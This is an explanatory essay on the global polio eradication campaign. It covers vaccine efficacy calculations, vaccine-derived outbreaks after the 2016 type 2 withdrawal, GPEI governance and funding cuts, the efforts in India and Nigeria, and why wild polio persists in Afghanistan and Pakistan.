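The strength of a vaccine affects how many doses a campaign has to give each child. Suppose each dose protects 20% of the children who are still unprotected. Then 80% remain unprotected after one dose, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) after two, and 0.8^*n* after *n* doses, so the share protected is 1 − 0.8^*n*.

If R0 is 12, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/12, or about 91.7%. Eleven doses protect 91.4% of children, just below the threshold, and twelve protect 93.1%, so every child needs twelve doses.

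If vaccinators miss the same 5% of children in every round, the share protected after *n* doses is at most 0.95 × (1 − 0.8^*n*), and the other children need 16 doses each to bring the total above the threshold. If vaccinators always miss the same 9%, no number of doses is enough, because fully protecting every other child would protect only 91% of the total.

The next table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger vaccines, with R0 still at 12.

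| Protection per dose | Doses if every child is reached | Doses if the same 5% are always missed | Doses if the same 9% are always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 32 | No number is enough |
| 20% | 12 | 16 | No number is enough |
| 30% | 7 | 10 | No number is enough |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | No number is enough |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | No number is enough |

The formula agrees with the estimates from Uttar Pradesh. Imperial College London reports that a child needed five doses of the type 1 vaccine for an 80% chance of protection, compared with 14 doses of the three-type vaccine. The formula gives 83% after five doses at 30% protection per dose, and 80% after 14 doses at 11% per dose.

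A weak vaccine also leaves less room for mistakes. With 12 doses that each protect 30% of children, a campaign can permanently miss up to 7% of them and still reach the threshold. If each dose protects 20%, it can miss only 1.6%. If each dose protects 10%, 12 doses are not enough even when vaccinators miss nobody. The same standard of management could therefore succeed in one state and fail in another where the vaccine works less well.

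A campaign's success can depend on whether vaccinators miss different children each round or the same ones. If they miss 10% of children in every round, but at random, each round protects 0.9 × 20%, or 18%, of those still unprotected, and the campaign needs 13 rounds instead of 12. But if they always miss the same 9%, the campaign cannot succeed however many rounds it runs. A coverage figure of 90% could describe either campaign.

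Stopping polio is harder than the example suggests. The estimates from India are for protection against paralysis, but the vaccine also has to prevent children from infecting others. Grassly cites an Indian study that found wild type 1 virus in 15% of healthy children who had been in contact with polio patients, although these children had received at least 10 doses of vaccine. They probably shed much less virus than unvaccinated children, and it is unclear how many people they infected. Babies are also born unprotected, and with six campaign rounds a year, a child is two years old before receiving 12 doses.

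By the two-way test, the limit in northern India before 2005 was at least partly technical. With 10% protection per dose and an R0 of 12, every child needed 24 doses, and children there had received an average of 15 in one of the largest vaccination efforts in the world. A better campaign might have succeeded with the old vaccine, but it would have had to be extraordinarily good. Where vaccinators keep missing the same tenth of the children, a stronger vaccine cannot remove the limit, because it is organizational.

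### How the vaccine can start outbreaks

The vaccine virus mutates as it multiplies in a child's gut, and some mutations, often quickly, undo the few changes that made it weak. In most places this does little harm, because the child sheds the virus only for a while and people nearby are immune. But where many children are unvaccinated, the virus can pass from one to the next for months and regain its full ability to spread and paralyze. Scientists then call it circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus (cVDPV).

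Laboratories recognize these strains by comparing about 900 of their genetic letters with those of the vaccine. They classify a strain as vaccine-derived when at least 1% of the letters have changed, or 0.6% for type 2. Poliovirus changes by about 1% a year, so a strain that has changed this much has usually been multiplying for many months.

Scientists had long known that vaccine-derived poliovirus could cause outbreaks, but they did not confirm one until 2000, in Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Later studies in Nigeria and Indonesia found that vaccine-derived strains were about as likely to paralyze people as wild virus.

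These outbreaks have both a technical and an organizational cause. The vaccine virus is genetically unstable, but it can spread for long only where many children are unprotected. Very high coverage prevents this, but low coverage is dangerous because vaccinators introduce live virus into a community and leave many of its children unprotected.

### The withdrawal of type 2 vaccine in 2016

By 2015 the case for continuing to give children type 2 vaccine was weak. Wild type 2 virus had not appeared since 1999. According to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent* (2015), type 2 accounted for more than 97% of the 686 cases of paralysis from circulating vaccine-derived strains since 2006. The type 2 component of the oral vaccine also interfered with the other two types. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that has run the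 polio campaign since 1988, decided to remove it everywhere at once.

Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3. GPEI also required 126 countries to add at least one dose of IPV to their routine schedules, so children would still have some protection against paralysis from type 2. It kept an emergency stockpile of vaccine containing only live type 2 virus.

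The planners knew that some type 2 virus would probably still be spreading and that children born after April 2016 would have no gut immunity to it. They expected to stop any outbreaks in the first two or three years, while most older children were still immune. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues, 2020) reports that forecasts showed the number of outbreaks falling toward zero within four years.

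The withdrawal seemed to work at first, with cases in only four countries in the first two years. Sutter, who was then working in WHO's polio department, called it a major achievement in *Study shows "the switch" was a success, but challenges remain*. But in the fourth year cases rose from 84 in 7 countries to 544 in 21, and in the fifth they exceeded 1,000.

GPEI later commissioned Sutter and a colleague, Natalia Molodecky, to evaluate the withdrawal. A draft that GPEI (2024) published in April called it "an unqualified failure", and the final report in September called it "a failure". In the eight years after the withdrawal, GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks, and circulating type 2 strains paralyzed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, or more than 400 a year. Between January 2010 and April 2016, those strains had caused 318 cases in 15 countries, or about 50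 a year.

This comparison leaves out the children whom the withdrawal protected. Before 2016, the three-type vaccine directly paralyzed 200 to 400 children a year, and removing type 2 must have prevented some of those cases. But even at 400 a year, type 2 would have had to cause about nine-tenths of them for the number prevented to match the roughly 2,900 additional outbreak cases.

Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame the response to outbreaks. They attribute 42% of virus detections in the crucial fourth year to campaigns that covered too small an area. Only 26% came from areas where at least two recent campaigns had failed to stop the virus. For 44% of detections, the next campaign began more than three months after headquarters learned of the virus. They also fault GPEI's leaders for failing to recognize how serious the problem had become.

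Their best evidence is that some countries stopped outbreaks with the same type of vaccine. Pakistan and Syria quickly ended the outbreaks that appeared soon after the withdrawal, partly through large campaigns with both live type 2 vaccine and IPV. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not, and the virus spread to their neighbors. Pakistan stopped type 2 again after an outbreak that began in 2019, but this is less encouraging because the outbreak took two years to stop and caused more than 500 cases across Pakistan and Afghanistan. Lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic may also have slowed the virus.

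Some of the preparations had been inadequate too. In an annex to the draft, GPEI (2024) recorded that not all countries using OPV had given at least one dose of IPV, as required. IPV was in short supply, and Ghana did not introduce it until June 2018, according to *Response to back-to-back outbreaks of circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2*. The emergency stockpile was also too small, which was one reason campaigns did not cover a large enough area.

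The vaccine made these failures much more harmful. To stop an outbreak of type 2, health workers had to give children live type 2 virus, and if they missed too many children, they could start another outbreak. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 of the 26 separate type 2 strains detected in the eight years after the withdrawal came from vaccine used inside the country. Better campaigns might have prevented this, but so might a vaccine that was less likely to mutate. The episode supports the organizational half of the third premise, but it doesn't show that the technology was good enough.

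GPEI will eventually have to withdraw types 1 and 3 from the oral vaccine as well. Molodecky and Sutter argue that it should first show that it can stop current outbreaks. Type 1 paralyzes about ten times as large a share of the people it infects as type 2 does, so a second failed withdrawal could be much worse.

### A more stable vaccine

The novel oral polio vaccine type 2 (nOPV2) is a redesigned version of Sabin's type 2 virus. According to *Higher stability of novel live-attenuated oral poliovirus type 2 (nOPV2)*, scientists stabilized the part of the genome that keeps the virus weak, so that mutations are less likely to restore its strength. They also moved another genetic element to make it harder for the virus to become dangerous by exchanging genes with related viruses. WHO authorized nOPV2 for emergency use in November 2020, and countries began using it against outbreaks in March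 2021.

nOPV2 seems to protect children about as well as the old type 2 vaccine. *Advances and challenges in poliomyelitis vaccines* describes a trial in The Gambia in which about 49% of infants developed antibodies, with nearly identical results for three production lots, and protection was high after two doses. An analysis of outbreaks in Nigeria estimated that an average campaign with nOPV2 reduced the number of susceptible people by 42%, compared with 38% for the old vaccine. The margins of error overlap widely, so this doesn't show that nOPV2 protects better. Its advantage is that it is less likely to start new outbreaks. *Safety of nOPV2 administered during a supplementary immunisation activity in Uganda, 2022* points out that the clinical trials found no safety problems but were fairly small. WHO required countries to monitor safety closely during the emergency authorization.

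By late 2023, 16 countries had used more than 800 million doses of nOPV2, according to Fine. Reported type 2 cases fell from 689 in 2022 to 364 in 2023. Children's immunity from earlier campaigns and infections contributed to this drop, and the new vaccine may have too. But nOPV2 is not completely stable. In Uganda, scientists found a strain that had exchanged genes with other viruses and regained the ability to attack nerves.

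Countries have stopped many individual outbreaks, some with the old vaccine and others with nOPV2. By the time of the 2024 evaluation, Nigeria had stopped all but two of its 14 type 2 strains, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had stopped about 70% of its 26. But one Nigerian strain that appeared in July 2020 was still spreading after nOPV2 arrived, and it had caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries. nOPV2 starts fewer outbreaks than the old vaccine, but it doesn't help much against an outbreak that is already spreading if campaigns are late or miss too many children.

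Progress has continued slowly since then. *The Glass Mountain* (2025), by the Independent Monitoring Board, which reports publicly on GPEI's performance, found 23% fewer vaccine-derived cases by early August 2025 than at the same point in 2024. It also described slow, ineffective responses in Nigeria and an outbreak in Yemen that was uncontrolled because vaccinators had limited access. In May 2026, WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* gave 2028 as the target for stopping type 2 outbreaks.

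The prospect of a better vaccine also did some harm. Molodecky and Sutter found that some countries delayed their response to outbreaks while they waited for nOPV2, because they had heard about the risks of the old vaccine. Their caution was understandable because a poor campaign with the old vaccine could start another outbreak. But the virus kept spreading meanwhile, and each month more children were born without immunity to type 2.

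Researchers are developing similar vaccines for the other two types. *Safety and immunogenicity of novel live attenuated type 1 and type 3* reports the first trial in people, among healthy American adults.

### Whether planners drew the wrong lesson from smallpox

T. Jacob John, an Indian virologist, thinks the polio campaign's troubles began with its choice of smallpox as a model. In *Should there be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication?* (John, 2019), he writes that experts "seemed to have learned wrong lessons from smallpox eradication". Smallpox had taken 16 years by his count, so planners allowed 12 for polio. A live vaccine had ended smallpox, so they relied entirely on live vaccine for polio and ignored IPV. He adds that the malaria campaign should have taught them not to depend on a single tool everywhere, but that they had already forgotten this.

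Grassly's account of why GPEI chose OPV is a partial answer. OPV was easier to give and much better at producing gut immunity, and a campaign has to stop infection as well as paralysis. Israel's experience in 2013 supports that choice, because wild virus spread there even though the country was fairly rich and had relied on IPV for eight years. Replacing OPV with IPV in Uttar Pradesh would have protected many children from paralysis but would probably have left the virus spreading among them.

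Davis and Mbabazi offer another defense, that both campaigns changed their methods. The smallpox campaign adopted surveillance and containment and the two-pronged needle, and the polio campaign adopted the vaccine with only types 1 and 3. This is true, but the polio campaign was slow to change. It began using that vaccine in December 2009, nine years after its original deadline for eradication.

John is most persuasive when he criticizes GPEI for relying on OPV alone. The Kolkata trial suggests that IPV works well when added to OPV, and Pakistan and Syria used both against type 2. If GPEI had promoted IPV earlier, manufacturers might have built enough capacity to avoid the shortages after 2016. But that is hard to prove, and IPV would have taken money from other parts of the campaign because it was nearly 14 times the price of OPV.

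Sparrow and colleagues go further and argue that vaccination should never have been the only strategy. Chlorine inactivates poliovirus, so they want the campaign to invest in chlorinating drinking water. They would also continue vaccination indefinitely and aim to end the disease rather than the virus.

In theory, cleaner water could make a large difference. If it reduced R0 from 12 to 6, the threshold would fall from 91.7% to 83.3%. A campaign that always missed the same 9% of children could never reach the higher threshold, but with 20% protection per dose it would reach the lower one after 12 doses. OPV might also work better if children had fewer gut infections. But chlorine in drinking water does not stop the virus from spreading on unwashed hands, so R0 might not fall that far. Supplying a whole district with clean water is also a much bigger job than sending vaccinators to every house,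 and it depends on many of the same local governments that have struggled to organize vaccination.

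## How the polio campaign is organized, and how India and Nigeria stopped the wild virus

The campaign that delivers these vaccines grew out of a regional success. In 1980 Brazil began holding national vaccination days, on which workers tried to give oral vaccine to every child under five. Other countries in the Americas copied the idea, and in 1985 they set out to eliminate polio from the region by 1990. They missed that deadline by only about eight months, as Henderson and Klepac recount.

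In 1988, when the world had an estimated 350,000 polio cases a year, the World Health Assembly voted to eradicate the disease by 2000. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) took its four methods from the Americas: routine vaccination of infants, mass campaigns, surveillance, and "mop-up" campaigns in high-risk places. Henderson called the vote "an emotional rather than a rational decision" and said it came with no plan or budget. He also said that polio was not among the 20 or 25 most serious diseases in most developing countries. Supporters therefore proposed that rich countries pay most of the extra cost.

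### Who decides and who checks

WHO, UNICEF, the CDC and the service-club network Rotary International founded the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). According to Schleiff and colleagues, the Gates Foundation joined in 2000, and Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, joined in 2019.

According to GPEI's *Governance*, the World Health Assembly has the highest authority over the campaign, but it meets once a year. A Polio Oversight Board makes the main decisions between meetings. GPEI's *Polio Oversight Board* lists its members as the heads of the partner organizations and a representative of the donors. The board sets strategy and approves budgets, as GPEI's *Polio Oversight Board ToRs* (2024) states, and a Strategy Committee carries out its decisions.

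National governments run the vaccination campaigns but have little say on this board. GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025) records that officials from Pakistan, Nigeria, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo spoke briefly before the members approved the plan and budget for 2026. Nobody spoke for Afghanistan, and the head of WHO said the board needed to hear from it directly. The partners have also had trouble with this structure, and in 2025 they completed their third review of it since 2014, according to GPEI's *POB Response* (2025). The smallpox campaign, by comparison, managed with a unit of ten people in Geneva.

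Since 2010 GPEI has also had an outside critic, the Independent Monitoring Board. Its chair, Liam Donaldson, was England's chief medical officer, and one of its members, Tom Frieden, directed the CDC. The monitors analyze GPEI's data themselves and do not show GPEI their drafts. Their record gives their criticism some weight. In 2023 they warned that GPEI would very probably miss its goal of stopping wild virus by the end of that year and that vaccine-derived virus was not under control, and GPEI went on to miss its goals for both viruses.

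The monitors can embarrass GPEI but cannot force it to act. At the 2025 meeting, Rotary's representative complained that GPEI received too many recommendations from too many advisory bodies to know which mattered most. Donaldson replied that GPEI did not have to follow them all, but that when progress stalled it should explain what it would do instead.

### The missed deadlines

By Henderson's count, GPEI extended its deadline in 2000, 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2013, each time promising a more intensive effort. By the end of 2012 it hoped to stop wild virus within about three years, and it later changed the target to the end of 2023. In October 2024 it moved the dates again, to the end of 2027 for wild virus and the end of 2029 for type 2 vaccine-derived virus, according to GPEI's *Donors & Financing*.

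According to the same page, cases have fallen by 99.9% since 1988. They were already down by about 99% by the first deadline. The campaign has worked on the last 1% for the quarter of a century since then, and the decline has not been steady. Wild virus paralyzed 99 children in 2024, about eight times as many as the year before.

### Who has paid

Donors have given GPEI more than $21 billion since 1988. Smith estimates that the entire smallpox campaign cost less than $3 billion in 2020 dollars, so the polio campaign has cost at least seven times as much, even without adjusting older donations for inflation. An older page, GPEI's *Donors*, estimates that the countries where campaigns take place have contributed about as much again through the time given by volunteers, health workers and others.

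The largest sources of money appear in GPEI's *Contributions to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, 1985-2024* (2025).

| Source | 1985 to 2024 (millions of US dollars) | 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 6,179 | 546 |
| United States | 4,805 | 265 |
| Rotary International | 2,764 | 151 |
| United Kingdom | 1,779 | 18 |
| Germany | 894 | 40 |
| Canada | 834 | 40 |
| Japan | 594 | 8 |
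| World Bank credits to India | 502 | 0 |

Private donors have given the polio campaign $8.6 billion, more than the $8.0 billion from the G7 governments and the European Commission. Up to 2002, however, the United States alone had given almost $700 million, more than Rotary and the Gates Foundation combined. The Gates Foundation had given $50 million, a tenth of what Rotary had given.

A shortage of money explains less of the delay in ending polio than one might expect. The smallpox program succeeded although it was almost always short of cash. Polio programs in the endemic countries have received about $300 million a year for at least five to ten years, whether or not they made progress. One person told the Independent Monitoring Board that this was a "curse of affluence", because steady money gave managers little reason to improve.

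### The funding crisis of 2025 and 2026

Funding became much less steady in January 2025, when the United States announced its withdrawal from WHO. It also closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had paid for much of the polio surveillance. Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap* (2025) quotes a WHO regional director who put the annual loss at $133 million for GPEI and another $100 million for WHO's own polio work.

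The lost expertise may be harder to replace than the money. The CDC runs one of the specialized laboratories that identify polio strains and trace where they came from. Its staff left WHO's offices, and the US government prohibited them from communicating with WHO. The monitors reported that by September 2025 GPEI seemed to have lost access to the CDC's laboratory network, and they doubted that any other country could quickly replace it.

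GPEI's 2026 budget is $786 million, $323 million (29%) less than in 2025. The Polio Oversight Board kept the number of campaigns in Afghanistan and Pakistan unchanged and cut elsewhere. Money for outbreaks fell from $438 million to $300 million. GPEI also reduced surveillance and staff and dropped the extra vaccination rounds it had planned to raise immunity before outbreaks. The donors' representative warned that cutting surveillance and outbreak response together could mean finding outbreaks later and paying more to stop them.

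GPEI's *Investing in Humanity* (2025) lists the $1.9 billion in pledges that donors made in Abu Dhabi in December 2025. About $1.25 billion was new money, which reduced the gap in GPEI's budget through 2029 from about $1.7 billion to $439 million. Governments pledged only about 15% of the total, and Pakistan pledged more than half of that. The United States pledged $46 million, compared with the $265 million it gave in 2024.

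Reuters (2025) attributes the shortfall largely to a general retreat from foreign aid, led by the United States. Levin (2026) reports in *World Polio Day* that Britain has since decided to end its direct funding. The member of parliament Beccy Cooper argues against this in *The fight against polio is almost won*, saying it creates an immediate risk of a global resurgence. But the direct effect on the budget should be small, because Britain had already cut its contribution from $178 million in 2013 to $18 million in 2024.

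### How India reached the last children

India was the campaign's hardest test because the oral vaccine worked poorly in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. In 2009, India reported 741 cases, more than any other country. It reported 42 in 2010 and one in 2011, a girl in West Bengal who fell ill that January. WHO certified its South-East Asia region, which includes India, as free of wild polio in March 2014.

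India's national rounds aimed to reach about 170 million children, with more than two million vaccinators. The rounds still missed children, often the same ones each time, so much of the work went into finding out who they were. Each team had a local plan with a map and a list of houses for the day. Vaccinators marked each vaccinated child's finger with ink and chalked a code on the door, P if they had vaccinated every child in the house and X if any child was absent or the family had refused. Other teams returned to the X houses, and monitors checked children's fingers.

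House lists are little help in reaching families with no fixed home, so the campaign made separate lists of brick kilns, building sites and nomad camps. It also stationed vaccinators at railway stations and on trains. Local mobilizers recorded pregnancies and births so that teams could start vaccinating babies right after birth.

The campaign also had to address refusals in western Uttar Pradesh, where rumors that the drops caused infertility had spread among some Muslim families. UNICEF and its partners hired thousands of local people, many of them women, to visit these families between rounds. Muslim scholars and imams endorsed the vaccine, and mosques announced vaccination days. Around 2009 the campaign chose 107 high-risk blocks (subdivisions of districts) for extra work on clean water, sanitation, breastfeeding and the treatment of diarrhea, partly to make the vaccine work better.

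India paid for a good deal of this. The World Bank credits in the table, which are loans on easy terms, continued until 2010.

### Vaccine or organization in India

In January 2010 India began using an oral vaccine with only types 1 and 3. Roland Sutter and colleagues had tested it in a randomized trial, published in *The Lancet* that year. They assigned 900 newborns in India to different oral vaccines and gave each baby a dose at birth and another about 30 days later. The table gives the share of babies who developed antibodies after two doses.

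| Vaccine | Antibodies to type 1 | Antibodies to type 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-type vaccine | 63% | 52% |
| Two-type vaccine | 86% | 74% |
| Single-type vaccine | 90% | 84% |

The two-type vaccine was therefore clearly better than the old one and almost as good as a single-type vaccine against type 1. It also let one campaign work against both types, so India no longer had to neglect type 3 to fight type 1.

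If both doses in the trial were equally effective, each dose of the two-type vaccine gave type 3 antibodies to 49% of the babies who still lacked them, since 1 − 0.51 × 0.51 is about 74%. For the three-type vaccine, the figure is 31%. At an R0 of 12, a campaign that reached every child would need to give each one four doses of the two-type vaccine, compared with seven of the three-type. Babies in the worst-affected districts probably responded less well than this, so the two-type vaccine may have saved more doses there.

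India's own record cannot separate the effect of the vaccine from the effects of the plan for the 107 blocks and the extra work with migrants, because all three came at about the same time. Cases fell by 94% in the year India introduced the vaccine, which seems to favor the vaccine as the explanation. But India's yearly totals had been misleading before, with only 66 cases reported in 2005 and then 676 in 2006.

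Pakistan is a better comparison. It introduced the two-type vaccine at about the same time, but its cases rose from 89 in 2009 to 144 in 2010 and 198 in 2011. Nigeria's fell from 388 to 21, then rose to 122 by 2012. The better vaccine was evidently not enough on its own. This suggests that access and the quality of campaigns decided whether the new vaccine succeeded. It doesn't prove that Indian managers were more skillful, because Pakistan also had fighting in its tribal areas and severe floods in 2010.

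India's record before 2010 suggests that organization was not enough there either. The country already had detailed plans, monitors and a huge workforce, but it still had hundreds of cases a year. India most resembles the case in the first section's table where the two changes were enough only together, so it is weak support for the claim that the polio vaccine was already good enough and only organization was lacking.

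### The boycott in northern Nigeria

In 2003 Kano and several other states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination. Some religious and political leaders claimed that Western countries had contaminated the vaccine with HIV or with hormones that would make girls infertile. Most of the states soon resumed vaccination, but Kano's suspension lasted about 11 months.

The claims were false, but people in Kano had reasons to distrust foreign medicine. In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic, the American company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on children there. Eleven of the 200 children in the trial died, and families later sued, saying nobody had properly asked for their consent. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had increased suspicion of the United States. Many northerners also distrusted the federal government, whose president was a southerner. People also wondered why strangers kept bringing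 free polio drops to the door when the local clinic had no medicine for malaria.

The boycott ended in July 2004, after further tests of the vaccine and talks with religious and traditional leaders. Kano agreed to use vaccine made in Indonesia, which has a Muslim majority. The Indonesian product was the same kind of vaccine, so people's trust in its source made the difference.

By then the virus had spread widely. Strains from northern Nigeria reached about 20 countries that had been free of polio, including Yemen and Indonesia. Nigeria's cases rose from about 200 in 2002 to more than 1,100 in 2006, two years after the boycott ended. Many parents still refused the vaccine, and campaigns missed many other children.

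Kano is the clearest example of an organizational limit in the history of polio. Vaccinators had the same vaccine as before and could reach families, but the authorities and many parents refused it. A more effective vaccine would have made little difference. It is less clear what better organization should have meant. GPEI could have worked with northern leaders much earlier, but it could not undo the Pfizer trial or the war in Iraq.

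### Nigeria's recovery and its later outbreaks

Nigeria's recovery took more than a decade. From 2012 the government and its partners ran the campaign together from emergency operations centers, where they reviewed results daily during vaccination drives. Satellite images revealed settlements missing from old maps, and phones that tracked vaccinators' routes showed which settlements they had skipped. Traditional rulers helped supervise teams and spoke to families who refused vaccination. The work remained dangerous, and in February 2013 gunmen killed at least nine vaccinators in Kano. GPEI records $280 million from a World Bank loan to Nigeria between 2015 and 2019.

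By the summer of 2016 Nigeria had gone two years without a known case of wild polio. Then doctors found it in Borno state, where the armed group Boko Haram had kept health workers out of large areas. Genetic tests showed that the virus had been spreading there undetected for years. Wild virus had earlier gone undetected in Sudan for up to five years despite surveillance, according to Henderson and Klepac. Nigeria had four wild polio cases in 2016 and has had none since. WHO certified its African region as free of wild polio in August 2020.

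Children in Nigeria still get polio because strains descended from the oral vaccine continue to spread. One early outbreak of type 2 caused 278 confirmed cases between 2005 and 2009, and others followed the withdrawal of the type 2 oral vaccine in 2016. According to the Independent Monitoring Board, two or three good vaccination rounds should be enough to stop an outbreak, but many rounds in Nigeria have been poor, so the country has needed more. Donors continued to pay despite the poor rounds. But Nigeria's representative told the Polio Oversight Board in September 2025 that detections of the virus had fallen by 43%, with large reductions in Kano and Katsina.

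The Democratic Republic of the Congo had almost no transmission of type 2 in 2025, after years of large outbreaks. Its officials credited closer oversight, agreements that let vaccine through conflict zones, and campaigns run in stages where fighting prevented a full round. Chad, which has weak routine vaccination and has taken in people fleeing Sudan, was still struggling.

Distrust persists in northern Nigeria, but local organizers have learned to deal with some of it. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes a household head in Bauchi state who refused the vaccine because he thought illness was God's will and suspected a foreign plan to reduce the population. Rabi'u Baswua, an organizer, decided that another outsider would not persuade the man, so he asked a respected Islamic leader from a nearby community to visit. After several days of discussion, the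 man let his family be vaccinated. More than a year later, people in the settlement were still calling Baswua about their health. Persuading households this way is slow, and it depends on someone staying in contact after the project's money has run out.

### Eradication or control

Henderson never thought polio was a good candidate for eradication. At a meeting in August 1980, three months after WHO declared smallpox eradicated, he and the virologist Frank Fenner said no other disease was ready for eradication. Nobody invited them to the later meetings on the subject. By 2013 he still could not see a feasible and affordable way to eradicate polio, because the campaign had to stop both wild virus and the strains its own vaccine produced. He also rejected the argument that governments will pay for disease control only if promised eradication, calling it a "weak excuse" for failing to persuade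 them.

*Is Polio Eradication Realistic?*, a 2006 article in *Science* by Fenner, Miyuki Nakane and Henderson's successor, Isao Arita, argued that the world should aim for control, which meant holding polio at a low level, mainly through stronger routine vaccination. Polio was by then a minor cause of death and disability in most poor countries, and health workers had other work to do. Control also lets each country decide how much effort polio deserves, whereas eradication requires every country to continue until the last one is free of polio.

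Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens replied in 2007 with *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis*, an economic model published in *The Lancet*. They thought supporters of control underestimated its cost. As cases fall, each remaining case becomes more expensive to prevent, so officials are tempted to vaccinate less. Unprotected children then accumulate until there is a large outbreak, which costs more to stop than the officials saved. In the model, relying only on routine vaccination would cost about $3.5 billion over 20 years and leave roughly 200,000 children paralyzed each year. Keeping cases to about 1,500 a year would cost around $10 billion over the same period. They concluded that eradication, if technically possible, would be cheaper than control and prevent more cases, even if finishing it cost several billion dollars more.

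The argument depends heavily on that condition and on the assumption that spending will fall afterward. An example with invented figures shows how much they matter. Suppose control costs $500 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, that has a present value of $10 billion (0.5/0.05). Attempting eradication costs $1 billion a year for five years, or about $4.3 billion today. If the attempt fails, the world returns to control, and the total is $12.2 billion. If it succeeds, the world then pays only for surveillance, precautions and some vaccination.

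| Yearly cost after success | Total cost if eradication succeeds | Chance of success needed to beat control |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5.9 billion | 35% |
| $300 million | $9.0 billion | 69% |

These totals leave out the value of preventing paralysis, and including it would lower the required chance of success. But the example shows why the cost after eradication matters so much. In its strategy for that period, GPEI projects costs of $6.9 billion to $8.7 billion, at least as much as its budget for 2022 to 2029. Some of that money would pay for injected vaccine that children would also receive under a policy of control, so not all of it is an extra cost of eradication.

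Events since 2007 partly support both sides. India and Nigeria stopped wild virus after the smallpox veterans had doubted that eradication was realistic. The warning about wavering also looks right, since immunity to type 2 fell after 2016 and vaccine-derived outbreaks grew. But the campaign has not finished, even though governments and private donors gave almost $14 billion between 2007 and 2024. Reported cases stayed below 2,000 a year during that period. The world has in effect funded an eradication campaign that has so far achieved something close to the more expensive kind of control in the model.

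People inside GPEI have considered giving up on eradication. In July 2024 the Independent Monitoring Board asked GPEI's Strategy Committee whether it had a "Plan B" and got no clear answer, although WHO's head of polio said, "We can't just keep going on and on." The board learned of private discussions about returning to disease control and leaving each country to deal with polio as it does with other infections. Another idea was to focus on vaccine-derived outbreaks first, which could free up money for the endemic countries later but might let wild virus spread again.

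Three months later GPEI extended its existing strategy to 2029. Henderson had said in 2013 that the more the world invests in eradication, the worse failure looks and the harder it is for any country to withdraw. In September 2025, with less money than before, the Strategy Committee reaffirmed the goal of stopping wild virus within 12 months in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where it still circulates.

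## Why wild polio persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan

India and Nigeria stopped wild polio with oral vaccines that Afghanistan and Pakistan have also used for years. These last two countries therefore provide the best evidence that organization, not technology, limits the campaign. But "organization" there includes the Taliban's decisions, threats from armed groups and the lasting effects of an American spy operation.

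### Cases since 2018

The table gives the number of people paralyzed by wild poliovirus type 1 (WPV1), the only wild type still circulating.

| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 12 |
| 2019 | 29 | 147 |
| 2020 | 56 | 84 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 2 | 20 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 |
| 2026 so far | 42 | 7 |

The 2026 totals come from *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* by Memish and Ahmed (2026), who visited both countries in July with a Polio Oversight Board delegation. These totals are still rising. Afghanistan had 11 cases in July (KabulNow, *WHO Reports Four New Polio Cases in Afghanistan*, 2026) and 19 by August 23 (KabulNow, *Four New Polio Cases Reported in Afghanistan*, 2026). By October 7 it had 35, and Pakistan had five (GPEI, *Polio this week*, 2026). Totals usually climb in the autumn because polio spreads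 most in the warmer months and laboratories take weeks to confirm a case.

In 2019 Pakistan had five times as many cases as Afghanistan, and in 2026 Afghanistan has had six times as many as Pakistan. Neither country can eliminate polio alone, because infection spreads between them. The Independent Monitoring Board reports that 22% of Pakistan's cases in 2024, and 32% of Afghanistan's, were in districts along the border. One route of infection connects southern Afghanistan with the Pakistani city of Quetta, and another connects southeastern Afghanistan with northwestern Pakistan.

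### Virus in the sewage

Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so Pakistan's seven cases suggest about 1,400 infections, with a wide margin of error. Sewage tests reveal more of the virus's spread, and Pakistan collects samples at 127 sites in 87 districts. In 2025 the monitors described intense circulation in Lahore although no child there had been paralyzed, and a statistical model estimated a 50% chance of a case in the city.

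In 2024, laboratories found wild virus in 628 sewage samples from Pakistan and 113 from Afghanistan. WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives provisional totals of 608 and 64 for 2025. Pakistan's cases fell by 58% in 2025, but its positive samples fell by only about 3%. One possible explanation is that vaccination protects children better against paralysis than against infection, so partly immune children were still passing on the virus. Officials who looked only at cases would have greatly overestimated their progress.

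The evidence from Pakistan in 2026 is more encouraging because both measures have improved. The government reported in September that fewer than 10% of sewage samples were positive, according to APP's *Planning minister formally launches nationwide polio vaccination campaign* (2026). But the October 7 update still listed eight new positive samples from three provinces.

The totals can't show which country has more virus, because a country that tests more sewage will find more virus. The monitors considered the number of collection sites in eastern Afghanistan low compared with Pakistan's.

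### The near-success of 2021 to 2023

Afghanistan and Pakistan had only five wild polio cases between them in 2021, and many people in the eradication program thought better vaccination had brought eradication within reach. Natalia Molodecky and Roland Sutter, who had evaluated the withdrawal of type 2 vaccine, later examined the program's data and shared their findings with the Independent Monitoring Board. They found that immunity had fallen during those years, to below 90% in both countries. There had been fewer vaccination campaigns during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some used vaccine aimed at type 2 that worked less well against type 1.

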